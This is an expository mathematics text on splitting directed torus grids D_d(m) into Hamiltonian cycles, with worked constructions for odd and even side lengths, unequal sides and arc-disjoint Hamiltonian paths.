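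Each further lap of the old cycle adds k to v again. If k is coprime to m, the colour reaches all m vertices of the stack before it returns to the first, so it closes after mN steps and is a Hamiltonian cycle of the new grid. Otherwise it splits into gcd(k, m) cycles.

All that remains is to make the selections so that every colour's total k is a unit.

### The first split for d = 3

In the one-coordinate grid, each of the m vertices has three parallel arcs. Half of 3, rounded down, is 1, so we select one colour at each vertex, and the totals for the three colours add up to m.

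For m = 3, select colour 0 at vertex 0, colour 1 at vertex 1 and colour 2 at vertex 2. Every total is 1. In the new 3 × 3 grid, with each vertex written as uv, colour 0 raises v when u + v is 0 and otherwise raises u:

00, 01, 11, 21, 22, 02, 12, 10, 20, and back to 00.

For m = 5, we can select colour 0 at vertex 0, colour 1 at vertex 1 and colour 2 at the other three. The totals are 1, 1 and 3, and 3 is −2 modulo 5. On successive laps, colour 2 starts with v equal to 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2, so it too reaches every vertex.

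Totals of 1, 1 and m − 2 work for every odd m, but an equal division among the colours can fail. For m = 9, it would give each colour a total of 3. Then v would go from 0 to 3 to 6 and back to 0 on successive laps, and each colour would split into three cycles of 27 vertices.

### Selecting from more colours

We write the selections for the m vertices of a stack as m rows. If all the rows are the same, each colour's total goes up by m or 0, so it doesn't change modulo m. We get useful totals by using one row m − 2 times and two other rows once each.

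A colour in the repeated row then starts from m − 2, which is −2 modulo m, and any other colour starts from 0. Each of the two single rows adds 1 if it contains the colour, so the total lies between −2 and 2. The total is not 0 if every colour in the repeated row is missing from at least one single row and every other colour appears in at least one.

This is always possible for two or more colours. Put them in pairs, with the first member of each pair in the first row and the second member in all the others, for totals of 1 and −1. If the number of colours is odd, treat three of them as in the first split for d = 3, with totals of 1, 1 and −2. For d = 7, where we must select three colours at each vertex, the result is:

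| Vertex | Selected colours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 5 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 6 |
| 2 to m − 1 | 2, 4, 6 |

The totals for colours 0 to 6 are 1, 1, −2, 1, −1, 1 and −1 modulo m. Both 1 and −1 are units for every m, but −2 is a unit exactly when m is odd, and this is the only place where the proof needs odd m. The table also works for m = 3, where the last row occurs once.

In the first split, the same colours are available at every vertex, so one such table is enough. In later splits, different colours may raise x in different stacks, and a colour's total is the sum of its contributions from all the stacks. But within a stack, the same colours raise x at all m vertices, because the previous split treated those vertices alike. Park uses this repetition to combine the stacks, visiting them in the order of a tree and allowing any units as totals. A simpler version needs only the totals ±1 and ±2, and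 takes the stacks in any order.

We call a colour settled once its total is 1, −1, 2 or −2. As long as some colour is unsettled, we choose a stack in which it raises x. There are two cases.

- **At least two colours in the stack are unsettled.** Use the three kinds of rows for these colours, and fill up every row with the same settled colours. The unsettled colours become settled, and the totals of the others do not change modulo m. With m = 5, three unsettled colours p, q, r and one settled colour t, we could select p and t at the first vertex, q and t at the second, and r and t at the remaining three. This adds 1, 1, 3 and 5, and 5 is 0 modulo 5.
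- **Only one colour q is unsettled.** Since x carries at least two arcs, the stack also has a settled colour p. Fill up the rows with the same colours as before, and let p and q share one place. If p's total is −1 or 2, give q the place at one vertex and p the place at all the others. This settles q at 1 and lowers p's total by 1, to −2 or 1. If p's total is 1 or −2, exchange their roles, which settles q at −1 and raises p's total to 2 or −1.

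Every settled colour stays within the four permitted values. Once we have used a stack, all its colours are settled, so we never need it again. In the remaining stacks, we select the same colours at every vertex. No colour can be left out, because a Hamiltonian cycle has to raise x somewhere. Every total is therefore a unit, and every colour remains a single Hamiltonian cycle. The new grid again consists of stacks whose m vertices look alike, so we can repeat the split.

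### The second split for d = 3

For d = 3 we can write out the result for every odd m. The first split replaces x by u and k. Under the selection described above, colour 0 raises k when x = 0, colour 1 when x = 1, and colour 2 for all other x. In each case the other two colours raise u, which carries two arcs. The second split replaces u by i and j, so we must choose, at each vertex of the m × m grid, which of those two colours raises j.

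1. In the stack above x = 0, colours 1 and 2 raise u, and neither is settled. Select colour 1 where k = 0 and colour 2 elsewhere. Their totals are 1 and −1.
2. In the stack above x = 1, colours 0 and 2 raise u, and only colour 0 is unsettled. Select colour 0 where k = 0 and colour 2 elsewhere. Colour 0 gets 1, and colour 2 goes from −1 to −2.
3. In all the other stacks, colours 0 and 1 raise u, and both are settled. Always select colour 1.

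For m = 5 the totals are 1, 16 and 8, which are 1, 1 and −2 modulo 5. Since x = u + k = i + j + k, the old coordinate x has become the layer number s of the three-dimensional grid, and the selections give this rule:

| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 0 | k is anything else | k | i | j |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | j | k | i |
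| s = 1 | k is anything else | i | k | j |
| all other s | none | i | j | k |

Swapping i with j and colour 0 with colour 1 turns this into the rule for odd m that Park built in March from five two-colour exchanges. Two splits therefore give the same rule by a method that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

In D_3(3), colour 0 makes three laps of nine steps:

| Lap | Vertices |
|---|---|
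| 1 | 000, 001, 101, 201, 202, 002, 102, 100, 110 |
| 2 | 210, 211, 011, 111, 112, 212, 012, 010, 020 |
| 3 | 120, 121, 221, 021, 022, 122, 222, 220, 200, back to 000 |

In each lap, i + j and k follow the nine-vertex cycle found in the first split. Colour 0's total is 1, so the three laps start with j equal to 0, 1 and 2. Together, the laps contain all 27 vertices.

Further splits would work the same way, starting from a grid with more parallel arcs. D_7(3), which has too few layers for the method of counting rules, takes six splits, and D_11(3) takes ten, with no search needed in either case.

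## Higher dimensions when m is even

In September 2026 Park proved that D_d(m) has a Hamilton decomposition for every m ≥ 3 and every d ≥ 2, and a Lean formalization accompanies the proof. Earlier proofs had settled odd m, so the new cases all have even m ≥ 4. In June, Park had listed a uniform theorem for even m as an open problem. With Park's three-dimensional result from March, multiplying solved dimensions already covered 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and so on, but no dimension with a prime factor above 3, such as 5, 7, 10 or 11.

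The September proof again builds the grid by coordinate splitting. For even d, the method needs only a more careful choice of selections. For odd d, a parity condition blocks the first split, and Park gets around this by working with one extra cycle until the end.

### Why the selections for odd m fail

To split a coordinate x into u and v, we again select half of the colours that raise x at each vertex, rounded down, to raise v. Every colour's total must be a unit modulo m. The totals 1, 1 and m − 2 worked for three colours when m was odd, but they fail here because m − 2 and m are both even.

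Park showed in June that no other choice works for three colours in one stack. We select one colour at each of the m vertices, so the three totals add up to m, which is even. But each total must be a unit modulo m, and every unit modulo an even number is odd, so the three totals would have an odd sum.

The same count applies to larger grids. Two cycles are linked if both raise x in the same stack, and a group consists of all cycles connected through such links. Each stack contributes a multiple of m selections, which is even because m is even. Every cycle must have an odd total, so each group must contain an even number of cycles. If a colour consists of several cycles, each counts separately, because each must have an odd total.

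Conversely, if every group is even, suitable selections exist. As for odd m, Park works with pairs of cycles in the same stack, one of which gains 1 and the other −1 modulo m. For example, let m = 4 and suppose that three stacks link four colours p, q, r and s:

| Colours that raise x in the stack | Selected at one vertex | Selected at the other three |
|---|---|---|
| p, q | q | p |
| p, r | r | p |
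| p, s | p | s |

The totals are 7 for p, 1 for q, 1 for r and 3 for s, all units modulo 4. In general, Park chooses the pairs so that every cycle belongs to an odd number of them, which is possible exactly when the group has an even number of cycles. The direction of each pair can then be chosen so that the numbers of additions and subtractions for each cycle differ by one, and every total is 1 or −1.

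### Even dimensions

At the start, all d colours raise the only coordinate at every vertex, so they form one group of d cycles. If d is even, the first split works. The next splits also work if the groups for the new coordinates are even, which depends on where we put the exceptions.

For d = 6, suppose we select colours 1, 3 and 5 at vertex 0 and colours 0, 2 and 4 at every other vertex. Every total is 1 or −1, so we get six Hamiltonian cycles of the m × m grid. But v now carries three arcs, and only colours 1, 3 and 5 raise v in the stack above vertex 0. They raise v nowhere else, so they form a group of three and the next split fails.

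The following selections avoid the problem:

| Vertex | Colours that raise v | Colours that raise u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 5 | 0, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 0, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 2 to m − 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |

The totals are still 1 and −1. In each column, the last set overlaps both of the others, so all six colours form a single group for v and a single group for u.

Park arranges the exceptions so that the sets from each old stack overlap in this way. A group for v then contains all or none of the m new stacks that come from an old stack. Since m is even, the group has an even number of stacks. Each new stack has the same number of colours that raise v, so the total number of appearances is also even. Each cycle had an odd total, so it appears in an odd number of the stacks, and the group must therefore contain an even number of cycles. The same argument works for u, so no later split can fail.

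For d = 4 the method leads to a rule short enough to check by hand. With coordinates i, j, k and l, and s for their sum modulo m, one choice of selections gives:

| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises | Colour 3 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k + l = 0 and j = 0 | i | k | l | j |
| s = 0 | k + l = 0 and j is anything else | i | l | k | j |
| s = 0 | k + l is anything else | j | l | k | i |
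| s = 1 | k + l = 0 and j = 0 | k | i | j | l |
| s = 1 | k + l = 0 and j is anything else | l | i | j | k |
| s = 1 | k + l is anything else | l | j | i | k |
| all other s | none | l | j | k | i |

We can describe a vertex of layer 0 by k + l, j and l. Following each colour for one return gives these changes, where the conditions refer to the start of the return:

| Colour | Change in k + l | Change in j | Change in l |
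|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1, but 0 if k + l = 0 | −1, but −2 if k + l = 0 and j = 0 |
| 1 | +1 | −1, but −2 if k + l = m − 1 | +1, but 0 if k + l = 0 and j = 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0, but +1 if k + l = m − 1 | 0, but +1 if k + l = 0 and j = 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0, but +1 if k + l = 0 | 0, but +1 if k + l = 0 and j = m − 1 |

This works like an odometer with three wheels. After m returns, k + l is back at its starting value and j has changed by −1, −1, +1 and +1 for the four colours respectively. After m² returns, j is also back at its starting value, and l has changed by the same four numbers. Each colour closes only after m³ returns of m steps each, so it visits all m⁴ vertices. The numbers 1 and −1 are units modulo m for every m, and the rule also works for odd side lengths.

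### One cycle too many

For odd d, the first split starts with a single group of d cycles and cannot succeed. The totals 1, 1 and m − 2 nevertheless come close, because the third colour splits into only two cycles. Three colours then have four cycles in total, and four is an even number. A second split can give each of these four cycles an odd total. Park obtains the following colouring of D_3(m) in this way:

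| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | none | k | j | i |
| s = 1 | k = 0 or k = 1 | i | k | j |
| s = 1 | k is anything else | j | k | i |
| s = 2 | k = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = 2 | k is anything else | i | j | k |
| all other s | none | i | j | k |

Colours 0 and 1 each form a Hamiltonian cycle. Along colour 2, k decreases by 2 on each return to layer 0, so its parity there stays the same. j increases only if k is 0 or 1. Colour 2 therefore forms two cycles of m³/2 vertices, one for each parity of k.

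For odd d ≥ 7, Park combines these three special colours with d − 3 auxiliary colours, which are Hamiltonian cycles on the same m³ vertices that use additional parallel arcs. This gives d + 1 cycles, an even number, and Park checks that they also form even groups for each of the three coordinates. Further splits can then turn the colouring into one of D_d(m) without breaking any cycle. The result still has d + 1 cycles, one more than a Hamilton decomposition allows.

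The three special colours use exactly the arcs of D_3(m), which has a Hamilton decomposition, so they can be replaced by three Hamiltonian cycles. Park does this only after all the splits are done, because doing it at the start would leave d cycles and the next split would fail.

### The correction in three dimensions

The replacement is a new solution of Knuth's problem for every even m ≥ 4, and it is the proof's construction for d = 3. It is more regular than Route E because, within every layer except layer 1, all vertices have the same assignment. We again write *kji* for the assignment in which colours 0, 1 and 2 raise k, j and i, in that order.

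- If m is not a multiple of 3, layer 2 has *jik* and the other m − 2 constant layers have *kji*.
- If m is a multiple of 3, layer 2 has *jik*, layers 0, 3 and 4 have *kji*, and the remaining m − 5 layers have *ikj*.

In layer 1 the assignment is *ikj* except on the three lines j = 0, k = 3 and j + k = 3. The lines meet at (j, k) = (0, 3), where the assignment is also *ikj*. On each line, the assignment rotates all three colours at the two vertices nearest the meeting point, one on either side, and swaps two colours at the other m − 3. This layer supplies the change of sign that two-colour exchanges cannot produce.

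For m = 4, layers 0 and 3 have *kji*, layer 2 has *jik*, and layer 1 looks like this:

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | kji | ikj | ikj | jik |
| k = 1 | kij | ikj | ijk | ikj |
| k = 2 | jik | kji | ikj | ikj |
| k = 3 | ikj | jik | jki | kji |

From 100, which lies in layer 1 with j = k = 0, colour 0 raises k, j, k and k and comes back to layer 1 at 113. Continuing like this, we get the following visits to layer 1, with each pair (j, k) written as two digits:

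| Colour | Pairs jk at successive visits to layer 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00, 13, 31, 03, 11, 23, 01, 10, 22, 30, 12, 21, 33, 02, 20, 32 |
| 1 | 00, 30, 10, 31, 12, 02, 22, 03, 20, 01, 21, 11, 32, 13, 33, 23 |
| 2 | 00, 01, 12, 13, 11, 22, 33, 30, 32, 03, 10, 21, 23, 20, 31, 02 |

All 16 pairs occur in each row, so each colour is one cycle of 64 vertices.

The correction consists of the vertices where this decomposition differs from the colouring with four cycles. We call them the marked vertices, and we can count them layer by layer:

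| Layer | Marked vertices for even m | For m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | m² − 3m + 7 | 11 |
| 2 | m² − m | 12 |
| each of the others | m² | 16 |

There are m − 3 layers of the last kind, so the sum is m³ − m² − 4m + 7. For m = 4 this is 64 − 16 − 16 + 7 = 39, which equals 11 + 12 + 16.

### Why the correction survives a split

A special colour keeps every arc that leaves an unmarked vertex. Its corrected arcs from the marked vertices must have the same set of endpoints as the old ones, assigned differently, or two arcs of that colour would end at the same vertex. So when a route of the corrected colour leaves a marked vertex, it goes to the endpoint of the old arc from some marked vertex, then follows the old path to the next marked vertex.

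The number of cycles after the correction therefore depends only on the order in which the old colour's cycles visit the marked vertices and on how many of its cycles visit none. The lengths of the paths between marked vertices do not matter.

A toy cycle with the vertices 0 to 5 and marks at 0, 2 and 4 illustrates this. If 0 and 2 exchange their exits, 0 leads to 3 and 2 leads to 1, so the cycle breaks into (0, 3, 4, 5) and (1, 2). Now suppose that a split with m = 4 first lengthens the cycle to 24 vertices, and that we select its colour only at vertex 1. The path from 0 to 2 grows from two steps to 20, and the other two paths keep their length. The same exchange of exits still gives two cycles, now with 4 and 20 vertices.

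But a carelessly chosen split can change the order of the marks. Each marked vertex becomes a stack of m vertices, and the correction uses only the copy with v = 0. Take a cycle with the vertices 0 to 11 and marks at 0, 4 and 8, and let m = 4. If we select its colour at 1, 5, 9, 10 and 11, the total is 5, which is a unit modulo 4, so the lifted cycle is a single cycle. Starting from the v = 0 copy of 0, it reaches the v = 0 copy of 8 after 32 steps and the v = 0 copy of 4 after 40, so the order has changed from 0, 4, 8 to 0, 8, 4. A correction in which 0, 4 and 8 take over the exits of 4, 8 and 0 would leave the original cycle in one piece but break the lifted one into three.

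Park prevents this by selecting each special cycle only between two consecutive marked vertices, a stretch we can call its gap. The route then behaves as follows:

1. From a marked copy with v = 0, the route visits the marked copies in the old order until it enters the gap, and v remains 0.
2. In the gap, v goes up by the cycle's total k, which is a unit.
3. The route now makes m − 1 further laps of the old cycle. It reaches the old marked positions with v = k, 2k, …, (m − 1)k, none of which is 0 modulo m. So it meets no marked copy on these laps.
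4. At the end of the last lap it crosses the gap once more, which brings v back to 0. It then arrives at the next marked copy in the old order.

The order is unchanged, and only the path through the gap has become longer.

We can use the same trick for the next split, because every new vertex with v ≠ 0 lies on that long path. If we never select a special colour at a vertex with v = 0, all of that colour's new selections again fall into a single gap. The even-group condition still allows suitable selections under this restriction, since at most one special colour raises any given coordinate at a vertex.

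The first split needs a separate choice because there is no earlier v to use. Each of the four special cycles must have a selection at an unmarked vertex, so Park shifted the lines in layer 1 to keep the correction away from the vertices 000, 010 and 110 and the vertex with i = 0, j = m − 2 and k = 3. At each of these four vertices, a different special cycle raises i.

### The seven-dimensional grid with side length 4

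For d = 7 there are four auxiliary colours, numbered 3 to 6. They use one more arc for i, one more for j and two more for k at every vertex:

| Layer | Condition | Colour 3 raises | Colour 4 raises | Colour 5 raises | Colour 6 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | i | k | k | j |
| s = 0 | k is anything else | j | k | k | i |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | k | j | i | k |
| s = 1 | k is anything else | k | i | j | k |
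| all other s | none | k | k | j | i |

Together with the three special colours, this gives a grid with 2, 2 and 3 parallel arcs in its three coordinate directions. For m = 4, the grid has 64 vertices and 448 arcs. Six colours each form a single cycle of length 64, and colour 2 forms two cycles of length 32.

These eight cycles form a single group for i and a single group for k. For j they form a group of six and a group of two. The group of two contains the cycle of colour 4 and one cycle of colour 2, and the other cycle of colour 2 is in the group of six. Both groups have an even number of cycles, so the splits can proceed.

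At every vertex, one special and one auxiliary colour raise i. In the first split, we select the auxiliary colour everywhere except at 000, 010, 110 and 023, where we select the special one. Each of the four special cycles gets the total 1. Colours 3 to 6 get 3, 11, 3 and 43, all of which are −1 modulo 4. The eight totals add up to 64, one selection per vertex. Three more splits lead to D_7(4):

| Stage | Parallel arcs per coordinate | Vertices | Lengths of the eight cycles |
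|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 3 | 64 | six of 64, two of 32 |
| After splitting i | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 256 | six of 256, two of 128 |
| After splitting j | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1,024 | six of 1,024, two of 512 |
| After splitting k | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 4,096 | six of 4,096, two of 2,048 |
| After the last split | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16,384 | six of 16,384, two of 8,192 |

One of the short cycles of colour 2 shows how the paths between marked vertices change in length. Before the first split, it passes through 003, 000 and 100 in succession. The first and last are marked, so the path between them takes two steps. In the first split we select this cycle only at 000, which lengthens the path to 2 + 3 × 32 = 98 steps. The later splits add 3 × 128, 3 × 512 and 3 × 2,048 steps. In D_7(4), this path contains 8,162 of the cycle's 8,192 steps. The other paths between marked vertices take 30 steps in total,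 as they did in the 64-vertex grid.

Finally, we apply the correction at the 39 vertices (i, 0, j, 0, k, 0, 0) for which ijk is a marked vertex of D_3(4). Colours 3 to 6 keep all their arcs. The four special cycles visit the marked vertices in the same order as before, so the correction turns them into three Hamiltonian cycles, as it did in three dimensions. Each of the seven colours now forms a single cycle through all 16,384 vertices.

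### Five dimensions

Five colours leave only two for the auxiliary role, which is too few. A Hamiltonian cycle must raise every coordinate somewhere, but two auxiliary colours use only two arcs at each vertex. Since each coordinate must carry the same number of parallel arcs at every vertex, one of the three coordinates would get no auxiliary arc. The number of auxiliary colours must also be even to keep the number of cycles even, so the minimum is four and the method starts at d = 7.

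For d = 5, Park instead starts from many short cycles and joins them. Let m be at least 6 and call the coordinates x₀ to x₄. In layers 0 to 4, colour c first raises the coordinate numbered c + s modulo 5, and in the remaining layers it raises x_c. Every return is then a fixed shift of layer 0, so each colour has m³ return cycles of m vertices. Five changes join most of them:

| Layer | Vertices affected | Colours that trade arcs |
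|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | x₄ = 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| s = 0 | x₂ = 1 | 3, 4 |
| s = 1 | x₂ = x₃ = 0 | 0, 3, 4 |
| s = 1 | x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 2 | 1, 2 |
| s = 2 | x₀ = x₁ = x₃ = 0 | 0, 2 |

Each change affects exactly one vertex on every existing cycle of the colours involved and connects these vertices in rings of m, so each ring merges m cycles into one. For m = 6, colours 0 and 2 take part in three changes, and each goes from 216 cycles to 36, then 6, then 1. Colours 1, 3 and 4 take part in only two changes and still have six cycles each.

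A single last change joins the remaining m cycles in each of colours 1, 3 and 4 into one. It affects 3(m − 1) vertices (15 of the grid's 7,776 when m = 6), all in the part of layer 2 where x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 2. Each of the three colours changes its arc at 2m of these vertices, and each of its m cycles passes through exactly two of those 2m. Park therefore knows the order of the 2m vertices on the cycles without following the long paths between them. For each colour, working out where the new arcs lead gives a single cycle through all 2m vertices.

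The grid with m = 4 has only four layers, so the starting pattern does not fit, and Park uses another one. After the five changes, colours 0 and 1 are Hamiltonian cycles, and colours 2, 3 and 4 each have four return cycles of 64 vertices. The same kind of final change, now at nine vertices, joins each colour's four cycles into one, which gives five Hamiltonian cycles of length 1,024. Here some of the old cycles pass through three marked vertices, and Park traces the routes step by step to find the order of these vertices.

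### Questions about the method

The correction for odd d ≥ 7 changes the same number of vertices in every dimension, but this number grows like m³. For m = 100, it changes 989,607 of the million vertices in the three-dimensional grid. Most of them lie in the m − 3 ordinary layers, where the colouring with four cycles and the corrected colouring use different assignments throughout. Park asks how small a correction can be if it must leave the same four vertices unchanged, and in particular whether the number of changed vertices can be of order m². A smaller correction in three dimensions would apply directly to all odd d ≥ 7.

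Even the present correction is small compared with what the obvious colouring would require. In the obvious colouring, each colour of D_d(m) has m^(d−1) cycles, and joining k cycles into one requires changes at k or more vertices. For D_7(4), this means changes at 4,096 or more vertices for each colour, while the present correction changes 39 vertices in total.

Park also asks for a uniform starting point, meaning a family of colourings with a bounded number of coordinates that includes the five-colour case and allows the same kind of first split. This family would have to distribute the auxiliary arcs differently, because of the argument that rules out two auxiliary colours.

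In every split, Park selects half of the colours and confines each special cycle's selections to one gap. Other proportions, or selections spread over several gaps, might also work, but no one has found conditions that are sure to persist from one split to the next.

The last question is how quickly one can evaluate the finished rule. If we classify stacks by the coordinate that each colour raises and by the cycle of colour 2 to which they belong, there are never more than 4m² + 3d(d − 4) types after the first split. For D_7(4) the bound is 127, although the last split produces 4,096 stacks. Finding the next vertex on a cycle still requires determining the current stack's type, and Park leaves open how long this takes when m and the coordinates are large numbers written in binary.

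## m = 2, unequal side lengths and other sets of steps

Park's theorem for grids with equal sides applies only when m ≥ 3 and every arc raises one coordinate by 1. Outside those conditions, many grids still split into Hamiltonian cycles, but some have a Hamiltonian cycle and no such decomposition, and others have no Hamiltonian cycle.

### Side length 2

The grid D_d(2) is a d-dimensional cube with two opposite arcs along every edge, and its corners can be written as strings of d zeros and ones. For d = 2, it decomposes into two Hamiltonian cycles that go round the square in opposite directions. For d = 3, no such decomposition exists.

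In even dimensions it is enough to split the undirected cube into Hamiltonian cycles. Each corner has d edges and each cycle uses two of them, so there are d/2 cycles. Following each cycle in both directions gives d directed cycles that together use every arc of D_d(2) once. *A Highly Symmetric Hamilton Decomposition for Hypercubes* (Bouya, Mahmoodian and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ringel found such splittings in 1954 for dimensions that are powers of two. Aubert and Schneider extended this to every even dimension in 1982.

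For d = 4, we can get a splitting from the rule for the square grid. The first two coordinates run round a square in the order 00, 10, 11, 01, and so do the last two. If we number these four positions 0 to 3, the cube becomes a 4 × 4 grid, and the two-dimensional rule gives two cycles:

| Cycle | Corners in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0000, 1000, 1010, 1011, 1001, 1101, 1100, 1110, 1111, 0111, 0101, 0100, 0110, 0010, 0011, 0001 |
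| 2 | 0000, 0010, 1010, 1110, 0110, 0111, 0011, 1011, 1111, 1101, 0101, 0001, 1001, 1000, 1100, 0100 |

The two cycles each have 16 of the cube's 32 edges. With their reversals, they form four directed Hamiltonian cycles, which use all 64 arcs of D_4(2).

Exchanging the first two coordinates with the last two turns cycle 1 into cycle 2. Bouya and colleagues construct splittings with this kind of symmetry, where permuting the axes can turn any cycle into any other, whenever d/2 has no prime factor above 3. They conjecture that such a splitting exists for every even d.

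In odd dimensions this approach fails, because each corner has an odd number of edges and undirected cycles use them in pairs, leaving one over. A decomposition of D_d(2) therefore cannot consist entirely of cycles and their reversals. In *Hamilton decompositions of directed cubes and products* (2006), Stong proved theorems about products in which two opposite arcs replace each edge. Park cites this paper as earlier work but does not list which odd-dimensional cubes it covers.

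### Two sides of different lengths

Consider a grid with vertices (x, y), where x is taken modulo n₁ and y modulo n₂. When x wraps around from n₁ − 1 to 0, the sum x + y falls by n₁ − 1 instead of rising by 1. These changes are equal modulo n₁, but not in general modulo n₂. The sum can therefore number the layers only modulo g, the greatest common divisor of n₁ and n₂. This gives g layers, each with n₁n₂/g vertices.

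In two dimensions, a colour that is a permutation must raise the same coordinate at every vertex of a layer. Suppose it raises x at (x, y), so that its arc ends at (x + 1, y). Raising y at (x + 1, y − 1) would lead to the same endpoint, so the colour must raise x there too. The same argument applies at (x + 2, y − 2) and so on along the diagonal, which visits every vertex of the layer before returning to its start.

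Suppose the route raises x in p of the layers and y in the other q, where p + q = g. One return to layer 0 then takes (x, y) to (x + p, y + q). If p has no common factor with n₁ and q has none with n₂, x is back at its starting value only after a multiple of n₁ returns, and y only after a multiple of n₂. The route therefore closes after lcm(n₁, n₂) = n₁n₂/g returns. Layer 0 has that many vertices, so the route visits all of them.

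If a prime r divides both p and n₁, the route closes too soon. If r also divides n₂, it divides g and therefore q, so both coordinates return to their starting values early. If r does not divide n₂, only n₁ contributes the factor r to the least common multiple, so x returns early. The same holds for a common factor of q and n₂.

This gives the criterion that Trotter and Erdős (1978) proved in *When the Cartesian Product of Directed Cycles is Hamiltonian*. The n₁ × n₂ grid has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when g is at least 2 and is the sum of two positive integers p and q such that p is coprime to n₁ and q is coprime to n₂.

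In a decomposition, the second colour takes the arcs the first leaves over, so it raises y in p layers and x in q. It must meet the same conditions with p and q exchanged. Keating's criterion for a decomposition is therefore that p and q are each coprime to both side lengths.

| Grid | g | Ways to write g as p + q | Hamiltonian cycle | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 1 | none | no | no |
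| 3 × 6 | 3 | 1 + 2, 2 + 1 | yes, with p = 2 and q = 1 | no |
| 3 × 9 | 3 | 1 + 2, 2 + 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 × 6 | 2 | 1 + 1 | yes | yes |

The 3 × 4 grid has only one layer. A colour that is a permutation must always raise the same coordinate, so each of its cycles has three or four steps. Park instead rules out a Hamiltonian cycle by counting. A route that returns to its start must make 3a steps in x and 4b steps in y, for some whole numbers a and b. A Hamiltonian cycle would need 3a + 4b = 12, with a and b both at least 1. But then b would be a multiple of 3, so 4b would be at least 12 and the total would exceed 12.

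In the 3 × 6 grid, let the first colour raise x in layers 0 and 1 and y in layer 2. It visits all 18 vertices:

00, 10, 20, 21, 01, 11, 12, 22, 02, 03, 13, 23, 24, 04, 14, 15, 25, 05, and back to 00.

The second colour must raise y in layers 0 and 1 and x in layer 2. From 00 it goes through 01, 02, 12, 13, 14, 24, 25 and 20 and returns to 00 after only nine steps. Since y increases by 2 between visits to layer 0, it is always even there, and the other nine vertices form a second cycle.

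Parity rules out many more grids. If g is odd and one of the sides is even, then one of p and q is even and shares the factor 2 with that side, so there is no decomposition. The 4 × 6 grid does have one. Each colour alternates between raising x and raising y, one starting with x and the other with y, and both visit all 24 vertices.

### Three or more unequal sides

Curran and Witte's theorem guarantees a single Hamiltonian cycle once there is a third coordinate, even for grids such as 3 × 4 × 5 whose two-dimensional parts have none. No comparable criterion is known for full decompositions. Park suggests unequal side lengths for further work and regards the two-dimensional criteria as the first arithmetic constraints.

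The earlier methods do not carry over to grids such as 3 × 5 × 7. The three sides have no common factor, so the sum of the coordinates does not divide the vertices into layers, and there is no return map to study. We also cannot start with a decomposition in two of the coordinates, because the 3 × 5, 3 × 7 and 5 × 7 grids have no Hamiltonian cycles.

The counting argument that excludes 3 × 4 does not exclude this grid. There are 105 arcs in each of the three directions, and three cycles of 105 arcs could share them as follows:

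| Cycle | Arcs that raise i | Arcs that raise j | Arcs that raise k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 45 | 25 | 35 |

The numbers in the columns are multiples of 3, 5 and 7 respectively, as closed routes require, and every row and column adds up to 105. Any obstruction would therefore have to involve more than the number of steps in each direction, though these numbers alone do not produce the cycles.

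### Two Hamiltonian paths with no common arc

A Hamiltonian path, unlike a Hamiltonian cycle, need not return to its start. In 1985 Gallian asked whether every two-dimensional directed grid has two Hamiltonian paths that share no arc. Darijani, Miraftab and Witte Morris (2025) proved in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* that it does whenever both side lengths are at least 2.

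The result includes the 3 × 4 grid, even though that grid has no Hamiltonian cycle. One pair of paths is:

| Path | Vertices in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 21, 01, 02, 12, 22, 23, 03, 13, 10, 20, 00 |
| 2 | 01, 11, 12, 13, 23, 20, 21, 22, 02, 03, 00, 10 |

Together the two paths use 22 of the 24 arcs. The other two arcs lead from the end of each path to the start of the other, from 00 to 01 and from 10 to 11, so they can't close either path on its own. Adding them to the paths gives a closed route of 24 steps that passes through every vertex twice and uses every arc once.

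To find such pairs, we can number the vertices from 0 to 11 so that raising x adds 4 modulo 12 and raising y adds 3. We then try paths that end at 0, raise y at vertices 1 to t and raise x at vertices t + 1 to 11. Direct trial shows that this rule gives a Hamiltonian path when t is 3, 5, 7 or 9. Path 1 is the path for t = 3. Darijani and colleagues proved that a grid of N vertices has two disjoint Hamiltonian paths whenever it has Hamiltonian paths whose numbers of y-steps add up to N − 2, N − 1 or N. Here N = 12, so the paths for t = 3 and t = 7 are enough, because 3 + 7 = N − 2. Path 2 is the path for t = 7, shifted by 4.

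Darijani and colleagues also settled every grid with four or more dimensions, but only some cases in three dimensions. They conjectured that two disjoint Hamiltonian paths exist for any two different nonzero steps that together generate a finite abelian group, and they reduced the conjecture to two families of steps on the residues modulo k.

Park (2026), in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs*, proved the conjecture and the missing three-dimensional cases in May. In the first family the steps are a and a + 1, such as 3 and 4 modulo 12. Park shows that among the possible numbers of steps of one kind there are always two, perhaps equal, whose sum is within 1 of k − 1, as the counting condition requires. For the second family, Park gives an explicit construction. For three-dimensional grids, the proof starts from two disjoint paths in two of the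 coordinates and extends them through the third.

Every directed grid with at least two dimensions and sides of at least 2, even D_3(2), therefore has two disjoint Hamiltonian paths. But in three dimensions, two paths leave about a third of the arcs unused.

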